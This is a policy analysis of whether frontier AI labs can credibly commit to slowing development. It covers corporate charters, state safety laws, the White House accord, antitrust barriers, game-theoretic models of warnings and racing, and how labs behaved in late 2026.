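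Apollo could say so because it had negotiated the right to describe its own limits. But the end of access is a weaker warning when the access had a fixed term. If Anthropic ended METR's access, people would ask why, but OpenAI can let a four-month pilot expire on schedule without breaking any agreement.

### Can a company's charter hold it back?

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. This duty allows them to give up profit for safety, but it hardly forces them to. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and courts generally defer to directors who made an informed decision in good faith.

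Anthropic's stock market listing has made such a suit easier to bring. The shareholders who sue must own at least 2 per cent of the shares in an unlisted company, but $2 million worth is enough in a listed one. At Anthropic's closing price on 30 November, that was about 18,800 shares. But most people who hold that many probably want faster growth.

A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. Since 2020, Delaware has allowed this by an ordinary majority vote of shareholders, unless the company's charter requires a larger majority. Musk's xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada and had dropped that status by May 2024, but the press did not report it until August 2025. Rivals get very little protection from a commitment that a company can drop without anyone noticing for a year.

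Anthropic added a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the directors, rising over time to a majority. They could replace directors who abandoned a promise, but they would have to find out about the breach first, and they cannot fine the company or order it to stop a training run. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so the Trust could resist a few impatient investors, but not if nearly all of them opposed it.

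OpenAI has outside enforcers that Anthropic lacks. When it restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained a promise that a safety committee of its controlling non-profit could halt a release. They can pursue a breach even if every shareholder approves of it. It is less certain whether they would do so over a technical judgement about risk.

Formal powers can also fail when the people a company depends on oppose their use. OpenAI's non-profit board had clear authority to dismiss Altman and did so in November 2023. Nearly all the staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Employees who might hold a lab to a safety promise by threatening to leave can use the same threat against a board that tries to enforce one.

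### Fines under state law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes it illegal for a large AI developer to ignore its own published safety framework. The law applies in full to companies that have trained a very large model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must not make materially false statements about whether they are complying. They must also report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

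| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Helps outsiders detect a breach by | Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Faster incident reports |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who enforces it | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general |
| Can a lab rewrite its framework? | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | Yes, with similar disclosure |

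Fines of this size are trivial compared with Anthropic's revenue, and a single one would deter a lab only if it stood to gain very little by cheating. But a lab might commit many violations, and a court finding could scare off customers, so the full penalty may be much larger than one fine. Anthropic is also now a listed company, so investors who lost money because it misled them about its safety practices could sue under securities law for far more than $1 million.

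The more serious gap is that the laws make a lab follow its framework but let the lab decide what the framework says. Neither law sets a common level of risk at which development must stop or requires a lab to match a rival's restraint. SB 53 would punish a lab that secretly broke a promise to pause, but not one that deleted the promise and explained why, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The duty to publish changes gives rivals a warning, but it may come up to 30 days after the change.

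State law is harder for a lab to remove than a voluntary policy, because the lab would have to persuade the state legislature to repeal the law or Congress to override it. Labs do lobby for federal rules that would replace state ones, and Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have replaced them.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology executives signed with Trump in September, has no penalty for breaking it. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The accord asks for external audits, but the signatories can choose their auditors and need not give them employee-like access.

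The accord mentions that lawmakers might eventually enact its measures. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that this keeps a tougher system possible. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility.

The accord may even have made it easier for OpenAI to back out of a stronger promise, Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented its November pilot as fulfilling the accord, without mentioning that pledge. A lab that has made two promises can cite the weaker one as evidence that it kept its word.

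### An industry standards body

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, Rubio-Licht reports. Hassabis had proposed one in July 2026, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA is private, but federal law requires most brokers to join, and it can fine them or bar them from the business. A government agency oversees it.

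Without similar legal backing, an AI standards body could bind only the labs that chose to join, and only until they left. It might make broken promises easier to detect by testing every model the same way. Expulsion could hurt a lab if customers or insurers insisted on membership, but a lab with a large lead might accept expulsion to keep that lead.

Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone cannot change companies' behaviour. She wants common measurement standards, a way to tell the right outsiders about failures, and a duty to fix them. Testing before release would also miss a lab that used a dangerous or unexpectedly capable model only for its own research, so a body meant to verify restraint would have to inspect training and internal use too.

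### "We will if they will"

A lab is in less danger of being exploited if it promises restraint only while its rivals show restraint too. If Lab B races, Lab A does better to race as well, so B has every reason to believe that A will stop holding back, even without enforcement. A needs to be bound only to its promise to hold back as long as B does.

Suppose the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section build up evenly over a year. Lab A starts the year holding back and will race once it discovers that Lab B is racing. If B cheats from the start and A takes three months to notice, B gets 4 for a quarter of the year and 1 for the rest, or 1.75 in all. Holding back all year would have given it 3. B gains by cheating only if A takes more than eight months to notice.

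The condition also limits A's loss. If B cheats, A ends up with 0.75, compared with 1 if it had raced from the start and 0 if it had held back all year regardless. The sooner A detects the cheating, the less it loses. This assumes that A can still catch up after it notices, which may not be true if a three-month lead lets B's models build their own successors.

Someone also has to go first, and two labs can wait for each other indefinitely, as Anthropic's policy on delaying models showed. Many treaties avoid this by taking effect only once enough countries have joined. The Paris climate agreement, for example, needed 55 countries that together produced at least 55 per cent of emissions. Labs could sign a pledge that came into force on a fixed date after four named competitors had signed, so that no lab would be bound while it waited for the others.

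The labs would all need to agree on what counts as holding back, and current measurements are too imprecise for a tight limit. Suppose the labs had promised not to improve their models at more than 1.5 times the earlier pace. In METR's main analysis, described by Brinsa, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. A rival could have used these figures to accuse Anthropic of cheating, and Anthropic could have used them to deny it.

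A false alarm can end an agreement that both sides were keeping, because each then races in response to the other. A looser limit prevents some false alarms but lets a lab exceed the intended pace unnoticed. Limits on things that evaluators can check directly, such as the computing power used for a training run or the date it begins, would leave less to argue about. But they would control the pace of progress less precisely, since a lab can make faster progress with the same chips by finding better methods.

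The measurements would also have to be comparable. Anthropic gave METR its own version of a benchmark index, while OpenAI has published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. Neither series directly shows which company is progressing faster. Musk has proposed that labs test each other's models before release, which would give rivals some evidence of their own, but only about models that a competitor chose to submit.

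### Why antitrust law gets in the way

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without asking whether they did any good. They judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. An agreement to run the same safety tests would probably fall into the second group, but an agreement to release fewer models, or to release them later, looks more like a limit on output.

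Safety is not a reliable defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had stopped its engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society had argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures, and the Court said that such an argument belonged before Congress. A lab that defended a joint slowdown by saying that competition makes AI dangerous would be making much the same argument.

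Public conditional promises also carry some legal risk. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, told investors that the company would raise its prices if its only rival did, and would otherwise return to a price war. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. A regulator would probably object less to a promise about dangerous training runs than to one about prices, but a cautious lawyer might advise a lab to leave out the "if they will", which would remove most of its protection against exploitation.

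Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. That support could take several forms:

- Congress could exempt specific agreements, such as a limit on the size of training runs, while keeping the ban on fixing prices. This is the remedy Sacks fears would create a cartel, and a narrow exemption with an expiry date would partly answer him.
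- The Justice Department can review a proposed agreement and say whether it intends to challenge it. Its answer would not stop customers or smaller competitors from suing, and they can claim triple damages.
- The president can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies under the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial preparedness that gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. This would require an administration that wanted the labs to slow down.
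- A law could set the same limit for every lab. They would then have nothing to agree among themselves, and none could withdraw.

Labs could also send sensitive figures to an independent evaluator that published only whether each lab had stayed within a limit. This would address one of the main worries about sharing the figures, which is that competitors would learn a lab's training plans. It would not make the agreement legal if the agreement itself were illegal.

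## Do rivals answer these signals with restraint?

As long as antitrust law makes a joint slowdown risky, restraint can spread only if one lab holds back on its own and another chooses to follow. Kydd's theory gives some reason to hope that a rival would follow. But the rival might instead disbelieve the signal, or believe it and speed up.

### When a warning looks like manipulation

Labs usually justify restraint by pointing to a danger, and a rival may suspect them of exaggerating it. After Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking to release widely, Altman called this "fear-based marketing" (Ding, 2026, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*).

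*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* studies this suspicion in a game between two competing labs. Each lab has a private early-warning system that may produce evidence of an imminent danger. Each decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

The first of the model's two main results is a "hysteresis trap", in which labs wait until the risk is too high before they act, because they fear falling behind. Suppose a lab would lose 2 by doing a safety project and 20 from the danger the project removes. Without a rival, the lab should start the project once the risk exceeds 10 per cent. If it also expects to lose 6 by falling behind, it will wait until the risk exceeds 40 per cent. At a risk of 25 per cent, both labs would gain if both did the project, but neither will start, even if both believe the evidence.

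The second result is that a lab can undermine trust in its evidence by choosing what to show. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. A test raises the alarm for 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If the lab runs one test and always reports the result, an alarm raises the rival's estimate to 67 per cent. If the lab runs ten independent tests and reports only the worst result, a safe model produces an alarm 65 per cent of the time, so an alarm raises the rival's estimate only to 28 per cent.

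A warning is most credible to a rival that can almost verify the evidence itself. A lab with a similar model can repeat the test, while a lab that is far behind has to take the leader's word. Embedded evaluators could help by telling outsiders how many tests a lab ran, as well as how the worst one turned out.

### When a true warning speeds a rival up

Ding's model rules out manipulation by assuming that nobody can fake a warning. Lab A knows whether it has found a dangerous capability and whether its research is advanced. If it has found a dangerous capability, it can publish the evidence or stay silent. Lab B then either keeps to its planned pace or brings forward its next big investment in research.

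A warning tells B that the danger is real, which makes rushing less attractive. It also hints that A is ahead, because advanced projects are more likely to turn up dangers, and this makes catching up more valuable. Let q be the chance that a lab that finds such a danger is advanced. Let V be what speeding up is worth to B if A is advanced, v what it is worth if A is not, and C what it costs B once the danger is confirmed. A warning will sometimes provoke B to speed up if

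q > (C − v) / (V − v)

In Ding's worked example, V is 10, v is 0 and C is 6, so the threshold is 60 per cent. With q at 70 per cent, B expects to gain 0.7 × 10 − 6 = 1 by speeding up. Without any warning, B would have kept to its plan.

Lab A can foresee this. In the example, an advanced lab loses 3 if B chases it and a less advanced lab loses only 1, so advanced labs stay silent more often. If B chased after every warning, too few advanced labs would issue warnings for the chase to be worthwhile. B therefore chases after some warnings and not others, unless labs gain so much from warning that advanced ones do it anyway.

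| | Warning is worth 4 to Lab A | Warning is worth 7 to Lab A |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs that warn after finding a danger | 18% | 33% |
| Other labs that warn after finding a danger | 28% | 50% |
| Chance that a warning makes B speed up | 61% | 100% |
| Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points | −0.02 | +0.08 |

When lab A warns others about a problem, it gains protection if they fix it, plus any outside reward, such as a subsidy or good publicity. Large rewards can backfire, because they produce more warnings and make rivals more likely to respond to each one by speeding up. Without outside rewards, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk of an accident in this model, because a lab that shares the danger would not accept the drawbacks of warning unless the protection outweighed the extra racing.

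Ding's remedy is to let labs also report dangers confidentially to the people who can fix them. In one version of the example, the chance that a public warning makes B speed up falls from 61 to 8 per cent when labs have such a channel.

The result depends on B believing it can still catch up. If A's lead looked unbeatable, news of A's progress would discourage B. The model covers warnings, not delays, but a lab that delays an AI model on safety grounds sends a similar mixed message. When Anthropic said its next generation of models needed better alignment and security, it also implied that they would be very capable.

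Ding concedes that public records cannot show whether the Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's plans. The evidence is clearer that OpenAI reacts to news of progress elsewhere. OpenAI reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours that others had made a breakthrough.

An accident might not slow the race either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything, and finds that a limited disaster would have little effect unless it changed what the labs stood to gain, for example by leading governments to make them liable for harm. In some conditions, a disaster would make the labs go faster.

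### Hidden progress and the wish to go second

Restraint is harder to sustain when a lab can see only the models its rival has released. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If either firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm keeps pace with safety research until it discovers that the other has not, and races from then on. A firm that gets ahead is discovered only when it releases the resulting model.

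If the risk of disaster is low enough, no such arrangement can last, however quickly the firms detect cheating. If the risk is high enough, the arrangement lasts however long detection takes, because getting ahead of safety research is too dangerous for the firm that does it. At intermediate levels of risk, it lasts only if firms release their models soon enough after building them.

In an illustrative example, a firm's profits rise at a rate of 2 with its own capability and fall at a rate of 1 with its rival's. Firms discount future profits at a rate of 3, safety research advances at half the top speed of development, and the rate of disaster is 0.7 whenever a firm is ahead of safety research. Cheating is then worth 7 per cent less than keeping pace if the rival notices at once, and 14 per cent more if the rival never notices.

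Another model, in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), helps explain why a rival might not respond quickly. In it, each firm can stop only once, and permanently. If news of a stop travels very slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. If it travels faster, each firm is tempted to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped before it stops too. Better monitoring can make matters worse at first, because it makes waiting less dangerous.

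Trust also matters in this model. Firms that think their rival is probably the kind that never stops will race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to the end, and with high trust they will very probably stop. Hassabis and Amodei described much the same problem at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

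A rival that does respond may show only partial restraint. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during the period when AI takes over AI research. Racing labs get through this period in 18 months, and a common rule would extend it to 69 months. If one lab alone adopts the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals slow down somewhat, but the industry gets only part of the benefit. These numbers come from one illustrative scenario, and how rivals respond depends on how the labs would divide the prize.

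### What people did in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race of this kind. They recruited participants online and paired them as companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Players also earned points each round:

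| Player's choice | Opponent chooses safe | Opponent chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and players who tied split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the version of the game.

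In a nine-round race, two players who always chose safe development would get 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafe development could expect about 61 points each in the version with the lowest maximum risk, 27 in the middle version and 7 in the one with the highest. Mutual restraint was therefore much better in the two riskier versions, but it was easy to exploit. A single unsafe choice against an opponent who always played safe won the whole prize, for an expected 99 points even at the highest maximum risk.

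The data supported neither of the preregistered hypotheses. People chose unsafe development about equally often when the maximum risk was 60 per cent and when it was 90, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. A later analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants produced more interesting results.

Players tended to copy their opponent's last move. When a player had just played safe and the two were level, the odds that the player would choose unsafe development were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after an unsafe move by the opponent as after a safe one. Players who began with an unsafe choice were also more likely to make unsafe choices later.

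Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, being ahead did not reduce the odds of another unsafe choice.

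The experiment shows that people can come to match each other's conduct without any agreement, but we can't infer from it how strongly one company's restraint would affect another's. Each move depended on the whole history of the game, so a player who seemed to copy the opponent may have been continuing a pattern that both had helped to create. The participants played anonymously for small sums, could not make promises, and risked only their own winnings, not a shared disaster. Unlike them, a company has a board, investors and months to plan its response. The most useful lesson for labs may be that an early unsafe move is hard to undo.

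### What the labs did from September to December 2026

| Date | What happened | Did it slow anyone down? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed a slower pace | No |
| 29 September | All four companies joined the White House accord | No |
| 15 October | Anthropic announced that METR's evaluators had started work | Not directly |
| 9 to 18 November | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released new models | No |
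| 16 November | OpenAI announced a narrower evaluation pilot | Not directly |
| 22 November | OpenAI published a record of its progress in training | No, but it may have helped competitors |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced a training delay and a 14-day wait, and OpenAI proposed two principles | Only Anthropic |
| By 6 December | Anthropic had published similar data on training | No, but it may have helped competitors |
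| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement on cryptography | Not in general |

OpenAI matched Anthropic most closely on openness, though it gave its evaluators less access. It did not match the training delay. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours of Amodei's essay by endorsing two safety principles for the whole industry. These principles require less of OpenAI than delaying its own training would.

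OpenAI did not simply follow Anthropic, however, since it had published a framework for managing safety throughout a model's life on 18 November. InfoQ adds that Amodei acknowledged in a footnote to his essay that OpenAI had been assessing the risks of its internal training and deployment since the summer.

Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed a slower pace and joined the accord. As of early December, neither appears to have announced a training delay, a waiting period or embedded evaluators. A lab could slow down without saying so, perhaps on its lawyers' advice, but then its rivals could not respond to the slowdown.

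Labs kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and by 17 November Willison (2026) was comparing it with OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra. A day later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. These releases are weak evidence about whether any lab slowed down after September, because models take months to build and the labs probably made the main decisions earlier.

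The joint statement on cryptography shows OpenAI and Anthropic acting together, but on a narrow matter. Both had found weaknesses in encryption and told the US government about them. According to Digg, the New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research. They did not announce a pause in their statement, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Few labs would want to publish a way to break encryption, so a lab intent on racing would probably have done the same.

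### A shared speedometer without a speed limit

OpenAI's most costly signal of the autumn was its 22 November disclosure of figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better). In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that all developers use this measure, expressed as log-perplexity, to compare their progress and inform shared safety standards. He acknowledged that publishing the figures showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood.

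According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of 13 models for METR, found that the score had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then. At the new rate, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, instead of almost three years at the old rate.

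In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked OpenAI for sharing the data at a real cost to itself. The cost is sunk, since competitors cannot forget what they have read. But a lab that is racing might also publish such figures to impress customers and investors, and Ding's model suggests that news of rapid progress could make rivals hurry. The disclosure would encourage restraint more if OpenAI kept publishing the figures, because rivals could then detect a burst of hidden progress sooner. They would still have to trust the figures, which come from a test on OpenAI's own private code.

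Anthropic then published its own loss data, but warned against using the measure to limit pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports two objections. Labs might rely more on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful behaviour and has its own alignment problems, or they might use the waiting time to find better training methods. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 show why the first objection matters. They had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

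By 8 December the two labs still disagreed about both the unit of measurement and the point at which to slow down, according to AFP's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026). Anthropic's objections are reasonable, so the disagreement need not be a sign of bad faith. But each lab also has an interest in a limit that would constrain its rival first. Until they agree, they have no common definition of slowing down.

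### Reciprocity, public pressure or business as usual?

The exchange of training data is the best evidence that the labs have begun to reciprocate. Pachocki's call for shared safety measures linked to Amodei's September essay, and Anthropic published comparable data about two weeks later. OpenAI had also followed Anthropic in admitting evaluators. These steps were small, though, and in Kydd's theory a racer will also make an opening move when the stakes are low.

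Labs may also copy each other to attract staff. In his November essay, Amodei says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in a practice once a few people have told them this. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. He also argues that Anthropic, by racing to stay in front, pushes its rivals to race too. Competition for staff could explain why labs copy visible practices such as outside evaluation, but it gives them much less reason to copy a delay.

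Public pressure could explain many of the same events. All the labs faced the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in and the coming midterm elections, and more than 1,300 computer scientists had signed an open letter supporting slower AI development. Some of the pressure was against restraint. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* describes Barack Obama and Kamala Harris demanding public oversight while Trump warned that tighter rules could help China. Pressure seems the most likely explanation for the White House accord and the cryptography statement, because the government was directly involved in both. It explains less well why OpenAI did more than Google DeepMind or xAI, although OpenAI had more to answer for because its models had caused the break-in.

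The third possibility is that the labs have changed what they say but are developing AI as before. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled is consistent with this, and OpenAI's training record shows no sign of a slowdown. Both sets of data mostly reflect work that began before September, so they cannot rule out a later change.

So far, rivals have matched Anthropic's words and some of its openness, but none has publicly matched its delay. This is consistent with rivals reciprocating on small matters while changing little on the most important one. It is too soon to conclude that the delay failed as a signal, because OpenAI and Google had only about a week to respond, and a lab that wants Anthropic to go first would wait to see whether it really holds back until January.

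The three explanations predict different things from here on:

| Event | If labs are reciprocating | If labs are responding to pressure | If conduct has not changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic extends its delay | Rivals postpone training too | Rivals wait for public or official demands | Rivals keep to their schedules |
| Public attention fades | Labs hold back as long as their rivals do | Labs speed up | Labs carry on as before |
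| One lab speeds up | The others follow | The others speed up only if pressure allows | The others keep to their schedules |

Ding recommends comparing the date of a lab's response with the schedule it already had. If OpenAI postponed a training run in December, for example, its earlier plans would show whether it had changed its schedule. Evaluators embedded in the lab before the rival's signal could check those plans.

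Published loss data would be less useful for this purpose. At OpenAI's recent rate of progress, a six-week delay would change its log-perplexity by only about 0.018, which outsiders could easily mistake for ordinary variation between models. An evaluator inside the lab would only need to know the day training began.
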